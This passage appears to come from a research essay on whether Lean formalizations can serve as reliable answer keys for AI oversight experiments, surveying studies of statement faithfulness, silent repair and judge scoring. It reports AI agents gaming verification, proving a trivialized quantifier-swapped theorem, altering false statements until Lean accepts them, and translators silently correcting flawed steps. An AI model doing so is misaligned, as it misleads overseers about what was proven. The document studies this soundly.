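DeMillo and Lipton propose their own test, in which a company that believes its AI has solved an important problem submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, then sends someone to explain the proof and answer questions from the floor. This would at least direct attention to the written argument. But the society accepts all reasonable abstracts, and DeMillo and Lipton stress that acceptance doesn't certify a result as correct. An audience hearing about a 165-page proof for the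 first time would be in much the same position as the judge with one afternoon.

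## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A Lean proof can support a written argument only if both are about the same theorem. Comparing the two statements can be difficult even though they are much shorter than the proofs. A formal statement can be false or too weak, and searching for a proof exposes only the false ones.

### A false statement and an empty one

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which allows zeros, is easy to catch. An agent that looked for a disproof as well as a proof would find a disproof almost at once, and someone would correct the statement.

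*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives an example in which the mistake can stay hidden. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. On the real line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Here is a faithful Lean version, with the names slightly changed and the proof left blank.

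```lean
theorem evt {S : Set ℝ} (hS : IsCompact S) (hne : S.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f S) :
    ∃ m ∈ S, ∀ x ∈ S, f x ≤ f m := by sorry
```

The last line means that some point m in S has f x ≤ f m for every x in S. Either of two small changes produces a wrong theorem that still compiles.

| Version | What it claims | What a proof search finds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | f has a maximum on S | A proof |
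| `hne` deleted | The same, but also for the empty set, which has no point to serve as m | A disproof |
| `∀ x ∈ S, ∃ m ∈ S, f x ≤ f m` | For each point x, f is at least as large at some point m | A one-line proof that takes m = x |

The version with the quantifiers swapped is true of any function on any set, and its proof doesn't need compactness or continuity. An agent stuck on the faithful version could swap the quantifiers and prove that version instead, and the kernel would accept the proof. A statement with a complete proof is therefore unlikely to be false, but it can easily be trivial.

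### How often statements drift

In a pilot study of 400 outputs from a leading translation system, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of its formalizations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) built an agent on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, and 87.2% of its statements compiled. Two language models then graded each one for faithfulness, and a statement passed if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. Only 57.7% of the 227 passed. Human reviewers read all 67 statements that had compiled but not passed, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong.

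One of the 54 came from a textbook claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to be the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The agent had copied the textbook's words correctly but missed that "closed under inverses" implies that the inverses exist.

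Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with and without each of its tools. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but raised the share that passed the graders by only 27. Nearly half of the extra compiling statements therefore failed the graders' check of meaning. Among runs with error messages, 83% of those that took one or two steps ended in an accepted statement, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Hard theorems take longer, which probably explains part of the drop, but an experimenter can still treat a long run as a reason to reread the statement.

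Newer models do much better. Given one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced statements that GPT-5.2 accepted for 83% of the textbook items. The textbooks are public, so both models may have been trained on them.

Scores are far lower when an agent also has to decide what to prove. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave agents Python programs and asked for Lean versions with theorems about what the programs do. The benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main results cover 176 Lean files. Codex's and Claude Code's files always compiled, but their theorems scored only about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, for equivalence with theorems written by human curators. The highest score among five systems was 0.156.

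These scores are average ratings by a language model, so they don't mean that 10% of the theorems were right. When Miranda and colleagues compared a different model's ratings with human ones, the correlation was moderate (0.61). An agent could also lose points for proving a true and useful property that the curators hadn't chosen. *VeriBench* therefore doesn't give an error rate for translating a theorem that someone has already written. It does support Miranda's view that finding the right statement is a serious bottleneck, so the one job he leaves to the judge is hard.

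### Language models as readers

The usual check is to show a language model the informal statement and the Lean code and ask whether they match. The rule used by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly chosen textbook items translated by Aristotle. The majority agreed with 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances, but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

Rejections become less informative as translators improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling statements from the two newer models, but two other models with access to Lean reviewed them and classified only 4 as translation errors. One reviewer, Opus 5.5, had written some of the statements. But there is independent evidence that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent, because it gave different grades to the two statements in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

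This can happen even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the statements it rejects are unfaithful. If only 1% of the translations are unfaithful, that share drops to 8%. An experimenter building an answer key cares more about the statements the judge accepts, and the unfaithful share of those falls from 4.5% to about 0.1%.

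That benefit could disappear if the experimenter sends every rejected statement back for revision. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) analyzes loops in which a model keeps revising a formalization until it passes imperfect checks. It proves that such a loop can ruin a correct formalization only if a check rejects it by mistake and the revision then changes its meaning. The change survives only if no check covers or notices it, or if the loop keeps it because it brought the file closer to compiling. With a good translator, most rejections are mistakes, so a person should look at a rejected statement before an agent revises it.

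A model can also correctly judge a statement unfaithful without finding everything wrong with it. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked eight models to match each phrase of a written statement to the Lean code. GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful statements) of 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. Finding one defect is enough to keep a statement out of an answer key, so the missed defects matter mainly for repairs, where an agent that corrects the reported mistake will often leave another in place.

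The same researchers tested whether models notice that they lack information. One linear algebra textbook explains early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and a later theorem about a vector space V relies on this without repeating it. A Lean version that covers only complex spaces is therefore too narrow, but nobody could know that from the theorem alone. When the researchers withheld context of this kind, so that the correct answer was "can't tell", Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of cases and otherwise gave a definite verdict. An experimenter should give the reader the whole paper, including the page that introduces the notation.

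Theo uses back-translation as its blind comparison, which prevents the model that reads the Lean code from reading its own expectations into it. But a subtle mistake in the code can carry over into the prose translation and still sound right.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes such a case, found while formalizing a reference work on mathematical functions. The source lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all the zeros in one quadrant in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because some of these zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so the list would have no first entry. Lean accepted a proof of the theorem because its assumptions contradicted each other. The statement also passed as faithful under both direct comparison and back-translation.

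### Asking Lean whether two statements match

If a trusted formal version exists, Lean can do part of the comparison by trying to derive each statement from the other, as in AIProver's training. BEq and later variants such as BEq+ also work this way.

Two formal statements can imply each other without meaning the same thing. This is true of any two theorems that Lean can prove, because a proof can ignore its starting assumption. In that sense, the faithful extreme value theorem is equivalent to the version with swapped quantifiers, and to 1 + 1 = 2. The version of BEq that Zhang and colleagues used therefore also checks that each derivation uses the statement it starts from.

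They applied it to 183 pairs of accepted translations, each including one that a human expert had confirmed. Lean established equivalence for 113 pairs and left 70 unresolved. It succeeded on all 46 pairs whose wording was the same after normalization, but on only 67 of the 137 that were written differently. The language models had accepted every statement in these pairs, so most of the 70 are probably equivalent and the search was too weak to prove it. The test therefore gives strong evidence when it finds a proof of equivalence and almost none when it fails.

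Mohammad and Sheikh's method doesn't need a reference version. A language model lists facts that should follow from the written theorem and others that shouldn't, and Lean spends up to 30 seconds testing whether each follows from the formal statement. For instance, the extreme value theorem quickly implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an upper bound, but the version with swapped quantifiers doesn't help prove this.

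To compare methods for detecting formal statements that don't match the written ones, researchers assembled more than 2,000 pairs of written and formal statements. They introduced errors into over half of the pairs by mechanical rules, such as dropping a hypothesis, and set most of the methods to wrongly flag about 3% of the faithful statements.

| Method | Altered statements detected |
|---|---|
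| Does the statement compile? | 11.4% |
| Can an automated prover prove it? | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Direct comparison by a language model | 63.3% |
| Testing consequences in Lean | 89.6% |

The last figure is impressive, but the method was designed to find the same kinds of error that the rules introduced. On 384 real translations, it also agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The logical trap applies here too, because with unlimited time Lean could derive every provable consequence from any statement. The method therefore depends on the 30-second limit, and a much stronger prover might make it worse.

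In one of the paper's own examples, the method judged a formal statement faithful even though its meaning had changed. The written theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if it sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The formal version used monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The paper describes this change as a difference of convention, but the theorem is false for monoids, and looking for a disproof would have caught the mistake. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

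### Checking with numbers

Mei and Douglas combine language-model readings with two mechanical checks. The numerical check picks values for the variables and calculates both sides of an equation or inequality. The vacuity check looks for trivial proofs and replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder to see whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. This is how they caught the error about the Fresnel zeros.

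On three labeled datasets, between 1.9% and 9.2% of the statements that passed Mei and Douglas's checks were wrong, compared with 4.4% to 15.7% when GPT-5.5 read the statements alone. The lower error rates came with false alarms, since the method also flagged between 15% and 45% of the statements labeled correct. Neither mechanical check covers everything, because many theorems have nothing to calculate and sampled values can easily miss a formula that fails at a few isolated points.

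In an earlier version of the textbook dataset from *Beyond Compilation*, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct". Experts found a defect in every one, so none was a false alarm. Most of the defects were in the written source. In one case, the Lean version faithfully translated a false claim that a certain error is at most C|z|^(m+1), with a single constant C for every m and every z in the unit disk. For e^z and m = 1, the error is |z|, and no constant C makes |z| ≤ C|z|² true for all small z.

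A mathematician who reads a slightly misprinted theorem will usually see what the author meant and judge the proof of the intended theorem. Lean checks the statement as written, so in an experiment on judges the formal label would be "false" and a sensible judge would be marked wrong for accepting the proof. The experimenter should correct such statements before showing them to anyone.

### Ten thousand lines to state a conjecture

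Research statements often depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks, and those definitions need checking too. Mei and Douglas also ran their method on 617 pairs of written and formal statements from six research-level projects. Experts who reviewed the flagged pairs confirmed defects in 205, a third of all the pairs, and most of these were mismatches between the prose and the Lean code.

The Hodge conjecture is an extreme case. It concerns which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Buzzard's post on Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, which is over 250 pages at 40 lines to a page.

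*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an earlier and shorter attempt, is a public collection of formal statements of the seven prize problems. In September 2026, Buzzard proved that its version of the Hodge conjecture was true only because, under the collection's definitions, none of the shapes contained any points. Fixing only that would have made the statement false, since the definitions also allowed a map at the center of the conjecture to be zero everywhere. The same round of reviews found that the collection's definition of NP, a class of computational problems, had included every problem. The statement of a minor lemma in a new paper will get much less attention than these problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics and have official descriptions that anyone can read.

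The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of it. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

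Software can at least find the lines that need reading. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that collects only the definitions that affect a theorem's meaning. They used it in a preliminary review of 201 main results from OpenAI's October release. One paper claims that a two-dimensional object with certain properties exists, but the Lean theorem allows the object to have any dimension. Only 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations affect that theorem's meaning, and a reader who reads them can see that the requirement of two dimensions is missing. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the whole project, reported that the theorem matched the paper, although OpenAI's notes disclose the omission.

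### Is a proof evidence for its statement?

Nobody has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, but Buzzard thinks there is good reason to trust Axiom's statement. He writes that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

This is a good argument against many possible mistakes. If one sporadic group had the wrong definition, the real group would almost certainly be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But the argument doesn't work against definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list described a wider class of groups than intended, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove. A very broad entry would have led to a suspiciously short proof, but a slightly broad one might go unnoticed.

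A proof is therefore good evidence that a formal statement is faithful if most mistakes in writing it would make it false, but poor evidence if they would make it trivial, as with the empty version of the Hodge conjecture. A quick proof of an open problem can even suggest that the problem was misstated. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, which the company's AlphaProof system regularly tries to prove or disprove. When people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. The project has fixed 291 misstatements so far, even though human experts review every contribution.

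If a written theorem is false, an agent that keeps working until Lean accepts something can succeed only by changing the statement. A finished proof from such an agent is therefore weak evidence that the statement is right. It is safer to settle the statement before the search begins, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes result by using one that was already in *Formal Conjectures*.

An independently written statement would be another check. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it, long before AI could have produced a proof. In Carneiro and Commelin (2024), Commelin wanted to bring that statement into the current version of Lean, and to write it by hand even if AI did the proofs. If Axiom's theorem could be used to prove a version that people had written and checked, they would have much less need to check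 its 5,600 lines of definitions.

### What this does to the answer key

In textbook mathematics, an estimated 2–9% of the statements that pass the better automated checks are still wrong. Human audits by Zhang and colleagues found an error rate of about 4%. Most of the translations behind these figures come from older models, so the rate should be lower today. Research mathematics has no comparable estimate, but the defects in the six research projects suggest that the rate would be higher there.

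A wrong formal statement doesn't always produce a wrong label. The extreme value theorem is true, so a label of "true" based on the version with swapped quantifiers would be right by luck. The error rate for formal statements is therefore closer to an upper limit on the rate of label errors they cause, at least when the written theorem is true.

Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's. A perfect judge would then score 95%, and one who is right 90% of the time would score 86%. If debate improved a judge's accuracy by 10 points, the measured gain would be 9. That is accurate enough to compare methods of oversight, but not to show that a judge is right 99% of the time, which is closer to what Barnes wants to know. The errors may also be related, since a judge built on the same model as the translator could misread a theorem the same way.

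An experimenter who needs fewer errors has to pay people to read the statements, and those readers take on a smaller version of the judge's task. For most textbook theorems, they have to read a few lines of code. For a research theorem like the one with the missing dimension, they have to read a couple of dozen definitions, which an expert could check in an afternoon. But 5,600 lines for the finite simple groups would fill 140 pages, which could take longer to read than the eighty-page proof that began the problem.

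Definitions are still easier to check than proofs of the same length. A reader can test them against known facts, as Theo's agents do. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are tests or basic facts included partly for this purpose. A checked definition can also be reused in later theorems without being checked again, whereas a judge has to check each new written proof from scratch.

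## Does the formal proof follow the written argument?

Even when the theorem is formalized correctly, a Lean proof that uses a different argument from the written proof can lead an experimenter to label a flawed written proof "sound". The experimenter therefore needs a translator that preserves the author's mistakes, but developers seldom test for this because they mostly evaluate translators on correct proofs.

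### What should happen to a wrong step

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful translator. It must turn a valid step into a true formal claim and an invalid step into a false one. Breaking the first condition introduces an error that the proof's author didn't make, while breaking the second silently repairs the author's mistake.

Testing either condition requires a separate formal claim for each step. Here is the proof by the student who wrote both even numbers as 2k, translated one step at a time.

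```lean
theorem step1 (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
    ∃ k, x = 2 * k ∧ y = 2 * k := by sorry

theorem step2 (x y k : Nat) (hx : x = 2 * k) (hy : y = 2 * k) :
    x + y = 4 * k := by sorry

theorem step3 (x y k : Nat) (h : x + y = 4 * k) :
    IsEven (x + y) := by sorry
```

Each theorem lists what the step may assume and ends with what the student concluded from it. A prover then tries to prove each theorem and its negation. The step is valid if the prover proves the theorem and invalid if it proves the negation. If it proves neither, the result is inconclusive. Here, steps 2 and 3 are easy to prove, but x = 2 and y = 4 is a counterexample to step 1. The student's argument is therefore labeled "flawed", and the experimenter knows which step is wrong.

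Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good translation. Cornish and colleagues imagine a translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1. It would meet both conditions while discarding all the mathematics. Lean's results would then only reproduce the translator's classification of each step, which the experimenter wanted to avoid relying on.

### Translators that correct what they read

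To measure silent repair, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Human experts had marked all of the solutions error-free. The team extracted 12,784 steps and had GPT-5.2 write a subtly false version of each. Three language models judged 97.8% of the changes effective, and human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments on a sample of 219. Eight systems then translated both versions of every step, and a small prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove or refute the translations.

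The four systems trained for formalization often turned false steps into provable claims. Goedel kept valid steps true more often than the other three, but it also repaired the most false steps on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired fewer. Their prompt included an instruction not to correct errors and two examples of false statements translated as written, which may explain some of their advantage.

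False steps became provable in several ways.

| False step | Translation | Why Lean can prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | StepFun corrected the number |
| The segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | GPT-5.2 left out the geometry |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | The same equation, with n a natural number | In Qwen Plus's version, division rounds down, so both sides are 0 |
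| Change = amount paid + total cost | The same equation, with itself as a hypothesis | Claude Opus 4.7 assumed what it should have tested |

Only StepFun corrected the mistake in the ordinary sense. The other three translations still contain the false number or formula, so someone who checked only that the error was still there would approve them. The test also misses some repairs when the prover is too weak to prove a provable claim, so it gives a lower bound on how often translators fail.

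Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, gave translators whole proofs instead of single steps. They made 2,637 small edits to competition and textbook-style problems, each of which changed one number or symbol or deleted the reason for one step. For instance, a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, then to x = 7, might be edited so that the middle step is 2x = 16. A faithful translation would contain `2 * x = 16`, even though Lean can't then verify the proof.

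The seven systems rarely kept such edits. When the Lean proof contained either the edited or the original number or symbol, four theorem provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the edit 6.3% of the time on average. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the two systems built to translate proofs, kept 41.8% and 26.1% respectively. Most systems followed edits to the theorem's statement much more often than edits to its proof. On one of the two problem sets, for example, ProofBridge kept 79% of the changed numbers in statements and 39% of those in proofs. It apparently used the written proof partly as a hint about how to prove the statement.

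These percentages leave out translations in which neither version appeared, often because one automated command had finished the proof. Of 241 number edits to proofs in one problem set, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 3, reversed about 70 and produced neither number in the other 168 or so. An experimenter can't use those 168 translations either, because Lean never checked the edited step.

When Gui and colleagues deleted a step's justification but kept its conclusion, the systems usually supplied a new justification. Whether this produces a wrong label depends on which gaps the experimenter accepts.

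Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in one study and badly in the other. Cornish and colleagues gave it one step at a time, asked only for the claim and told it to keep errors. Gui and colleagues gave it the whole proof and asked for Lean code that compiles. The studies also used different problems and measures, but the contrast suggests that how the experimenter sets up the task matters a great deal. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. But a more capable model isn't necessarily more faithful, since GPT-6 Astra Ultra replaced the wrong factorization in the chat shown by Bastounis and colleagues.

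### Euclid, one sentence at a time

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, built a system called Pistis that makes it much harder for a translator to depart from the written argument. They tested it on 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*.

Euclid proves that if a triangle has two equal angles, the sides opposite them are equal. He supposes that one side, AB, is longer than the other, AC, and marks off a length DB on AB equal to AC. An earlier proposition then implies that the triangle DBC equals the whole triangle ACB that contains it, which is absurd. A much shorter Lean proof lays a mirror image of the triangle on top of the original. Lean accepts both proofs and treats any two proofs of the same theorem as interchangeable.

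In the first of Pistis's two stages, AI agents split Euclid's text into segments with one assertion each and write a formal claim for each one, leaving the proofs blank. A script confirms that the segments cover the whole text and that the claims keep its order. A supervisor, either a human expert or a language model, checks that each claim matches its sentence and sends mismatches back.

In the second stage, agents prove the claims in order. They may add intermediate steps but can't change the claims from the first stage, and each proposition that Euclid cites must appear in the formal proof before the claim it supports. If the agents can't prove a claim, they try to refute it by showing either that it contradicts the theorem's assumptions or that some figure satisfies the assumptions but not the claim. The student's first step about even numbers fails in the second way, because it still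 holds when x and y are equal.

This procedure refuted an AI-written proof of another of Euclid's propositions. The proof wrongly claimed that a certain angle was a right angle. The procedure also found two wrong citations in the English edition. In one, a proof that cuts a line in half cites the proposition about cutting an angle in half. These are good examples of a translator keeping an error, but they don't show how often that happens.

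Mao and colleagues also marked 50 gaps in the proofs, including 33 assumptions that automated tools couldn't derive from what came before. Few mathematicians would reject one of Euclid's proofs over such a gap, and the researchers concede that whether an omission counts as a gap is subjective. They therefore distinguish a gap from a refutation, which requires a contradiction. If an experimenter labeled every proof with a gap as flawed, a judge who accepted Euclid's proofs would often be marked wrong.

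The researchers argue that complete faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof has to fill the gaps that the prose leaves. Pistis preserves the claim in each segment but not necessarily the reason for it. If an author makes a true claim for a bad reason and cites nothing, the agents can still prove it with a good one. *FaithSieve* warns of a similar problem, in which a strong prover proves a coarser claim and skips over a local error.

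### Why wrong steps get changed more often

The best comparison of sound and flawed steps comes from *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tutoring system that translates students' proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. The team deployed it in a university linear algebra course and studied 23 sessions in which students wrote and revised proofs. Two researchers who knew the course compared each step with its translation, and the course instructor settled disagreements.

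| Steps in students' proofs | Number | Translated unfaithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (1.7%) |
| Wrong | 117 | 22 (18.8%) |

LeanSide was designed to preserve a student's mistakes when translating a proof into Lean, but it was about eleven times as likely to change the meaning of a wrong step as of a correct one. One language model divides the proof into small claims. A second writes each claim as a Lean lemma, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, and is told to keep the student's meaning even when it is wrong. A separate prover then tries to prove the lemmas.

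Lean will accept a false statement, such as `2 * 54 = 118`, when `sorry` stands in for its proof. But it rejects a statement whose types don't match, and some mistakes produce such statements. Suppose A is a 3×2 matrix, and a student writes AA where the correct product is AᵀA. The product AA doesn't exist, because the dimensions don't match. Lean records the dimensions of a matrix in its type, so the lemma won't compile even with `sorry`.

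LeanSide sends such an error message back to the model and asks it to try again. The easiest way to make the lemma compile is to add the missing transpose. The lemma is then true, so the prover proves it and the student's step appears as verified. Errors like this accounted for 12 of the unfaithful translations. When a correct step fails to compile, the translator can fix it without changing what the student meant, but fixing a wrong step may require correcting the mathematics.

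A system that has to return a finished proof is under more pressure to correct errors in the written argument, because Lean then rejects false steps as well as meaningless ones. Many specialized translators were also trained on correct theorems and proofs, so they may correct a false claim even when `sorry` would have let it compile.

LeanSide also marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. Its prover uses fast models, so that students don't have to wait, and a library of facts chosen for the expected solutions. The prover sometimes failed on valid steps that took an unusual approach. Students also left out details that a person would assume, such as the dimensions of a new matrix, and LeanSide might then treat the matrix as a real number. LeanSide wrongly rejected only about 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully, but one rejected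 step is enough to fail a proof.

### What silent repair does to a judge's score

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 written proofs, 200 of them flawed. The translator silently repairs 18% of the flawed proofs, so 36 are wrongly labeled "sound". If all the other labels are right, the answer key lists 836 sound proofs and 164 flawed ones.

A perfect judge rejects all 200 flawed proofs, but the answer key marks 36 of those rejections as mistakes. The judge therefore scores 96.4% and appears to have wrongly rejected 4.3% of the sound proofs. The comparison below includes two weaker judges, both of whom accept every sound proof. One of them catches half the flaws and is as likely to catch a repaired flaw as any other.

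| Judge | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every flaw | 100% | 96.4% |
| Catches half the flaws | 90% | 90% |
| Accepts everything | 80% | 83.6% |

The answer key lowers the strictest judge's score and raises the score of the judge who never reads the proofs. It also makes oversight methods look less useful than they are. If debate enabled judges to catch all the flaws instead of half, their true accuracy would rise by 10 points, but their measured accuracy would rise by only 6.4. In general, if the translator repairs a share r of the flawed proofs, the measured gain from catching more flaws is 1 − 2r times the true gain. The measured gain is zero at r = 50%, and above that, judges who catch more flaws get lower scores.

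The distortion is worse if judges and translators notice the same mistakes. A translator is especially likely to fix small slips such as a missing transpose, and a good critic will point out many of the same slips. If critiques led the judge to reject the 36 repaired proofs and changed no other verdicts, true accuracy would rise by 3.6 points and measured accuracy would fall by 3.6.

The 18% is only an example, because the calculation needs a rate for whole proofs and LeanSide's rates are for steps. LeanSide labels a flawed proof "sound" only if it misses every wrong step, and the flawed proofs in the study had about two wrong steps each. Guo and colleagues report that LeanSide very seldom labeled a flawed proof "sound". The rate for steps is more relevant to a long proof with a single planted flaw. The edits tested by Gui and colleagues suggest that translators that take in a whole proof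 and must return a finished one could do much worse.

Marking sound proofs as flawed would have the opposite effect and favor strict judges. If the experimenter treated every failure to prove a step as an error, and the translator failed as often as LeanSide did, about 157 of the 800 sound proofs would be labeled flawed. A perfect judge would then appear to have accepted 157 bad proofs. Requiring a proof of the negation before labeling a step wrong would prevent most of these errors but leave many proofs unlabeled.

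### Reducing the errors, and what it costs

The experimenter can translate the proof in segments, with one system writing a formal claim for each step and another proving the claims without changing them, as LeanSide and Pistis do. If a claim won't compile, a person should look at it before the translator tries again, because the error may be the author's rather than the translator's. The experimenter also has to limit how much the prover can do within a step. LeanSide warns the student if the proof of one step uses more than one major fact from the grading rubric, since the student has probably skipped part of the argument.

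Working in segments leaves more places for the translation to fail. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes a system that records which steps depend on which and turns each step into a lemma. In its best configuration, only 53.3% of steps were translated without an error, and writing the formal claims was the main source of failure. Newer models should do much better, but a long proof can be translated correctly only if the error rate is very low. Even if 99% of steps were translated correctly and errors were independent, a 400-step proof would be translated entirely correctly less than 2% of the time.

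Segments also take time and supervision. In a test on 15 of Euclid's propositions, Pistis completed every proof at an average cost of $15.60, and the slowest runs took about three and a half hours. An agent without its tools completed only six of the proofs within 12 hours per attempt, at $28.80 per success. These costs exclude the work of the supervisor who approved the claims, and Euclid's proofs are short compared with research papers.

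If the experimenter makes a flawed proof by planting an error in a sound one, the flawed copy doesn't need to go through the translator, because the experimenter already knows which step is wrong and can confirm it with a counterexample in Lean. The translator has to handle only the sound original, and LeanSide made far fewer unfaithful translations of correct steps than of wrong ones.

The original still needs a careful translation, because a flaw hidden in it would also be in every altered copy. Planted errors may also be too easy to spot. When Cornish and colleagues altered steps with simple mechanical rules instead of a language model, the share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable claims was about 9 to 11 percentage points higher on the harder problems. They suspect the mechanical errors were easier to notice and correct.

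In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes a Lean proof in small steps, each with a matching explanation in ordinary mathematical language, so no prose has to be translated into Lean. If the proof fails, the first step that Lean rejects shows where the written version goes wrong. This makes it much easier to keep the written argument matched to the formal proof, but the prose has one sentence for each small Lean step. Real proofs skip most of those steps, and filling them in is often what makes a proof hard to judge.

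People can audit a sample of proofs by comparing the written steps with their formal claims, without working through each whole proof. The audit should concentrate on proofs labeled "sound", because those include the silent repairs. In the example above, 36 of the 836 proofs with that label are flawed, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four flawed proofs. That is enough to reveal a problem, but too few to tell a rate of 2% from one of 8%. A more precise estimate requires several hundred proofs, and for research mathematics the auditors have to be experts.

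If the audit shows how many flawed proofs the translator repaired, the experimenter can correct the results. At a repair rate of 18%, for example, dividing a measured gain of 6.4 points by 0.64 recovers the true gain of 10 points. This correction works only if judges are no more likely to catch the repaired flaws than the others, which the auditors could check using the repairs they find.

Auditors should compare the written argument with the formal proof before they see whether Lean accepts the proof. Students using LeanSide recognized most unfaithful translations of their own steps, but they paid more attention to steps with error messages than to those marked green. In three cases they missed a mistranslation, usually because the system had proved the altered claim and turned the step green. Guo and colleagues considered making students confirm every translation before showing any results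 but feared that this would be too tedious, though an experimenter can pay auditors to do it.

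## What an unformalized proof tells us

Many written proofs never get a formal label, because an attempt to formalize them failed or nobody tried. A failed attempt isn't enough to label a proof wrong, even if a capable system spent days on it, because attempts to formalize sound proofs also fail. A judge may also do better or worse on the unlabeled proofs than on the labeled ones.

### Where formalization breaks down

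Bourigault and colleagues studied systems that use Lean to check short answers, and they divide the process into four stages. The system extracts the final answer from a written solution, translates the problem and the answer into a Lean statement, has Lean check that the statement is well formed, and then searches for a proof.

Suppose the problem asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and the solution correctly gives 10,000. The system can still fail to prove this answer. It might extract a number from the middle of the solution instead of the final answer, or write a theorem about even numbers. Lean might reject the statement because it uses a library function that doesn't exist, or the prover might run out of time.

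Bourigault and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether the answer is correct, whether the Lean statement represents it well, and whether the prover can decide that statement within its budget. A missing proof doesn't settle any of them. In research mathematics, work on the second question can use up the whole budget, because a translator that can't write the definitions behind a theorem's statement never reaches the argument.

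*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must diagnose each failure before continuing. The system solves a competition problem in prose, states the answer in Lean and tries to prove it. If Lean rejects the proof, a language model assesses whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. In one problem, the first solution gave π⁷ where the correct answer has π⁶, so the system had to solve the problem again. When the model attributes the failure to the code, the system keeps the solution and rewrites only the Lean proof.

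This works well for finding answers. MAGENTA produced verified solutions to all 93 problems from three competitions, and a wrong diagnosis usually meant only that it had to try again. If the diagnoses were used as an answer key, a wrong one would become a wrong label, and the experimenter would be grading judges against another model's opinion.

A failed attempt to formalize a proof is some evidence that the proof is flawed. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 proofs, 200 of them flawed. A translator completes 560 of the 800 sound proofs, and also 20 of the flawed ones by silently repairing them. It fails on the other 240 sound proofs and 180 flawed ones, so a failure raises the chance that a proof is flawed from 20% to 43%. Labeling all 420 failures "flawed" would still be wrong more often than right. If the translator completed 95% of the sound proofs and the same 20 flawed ones, 82% of its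 failures would be flawed.

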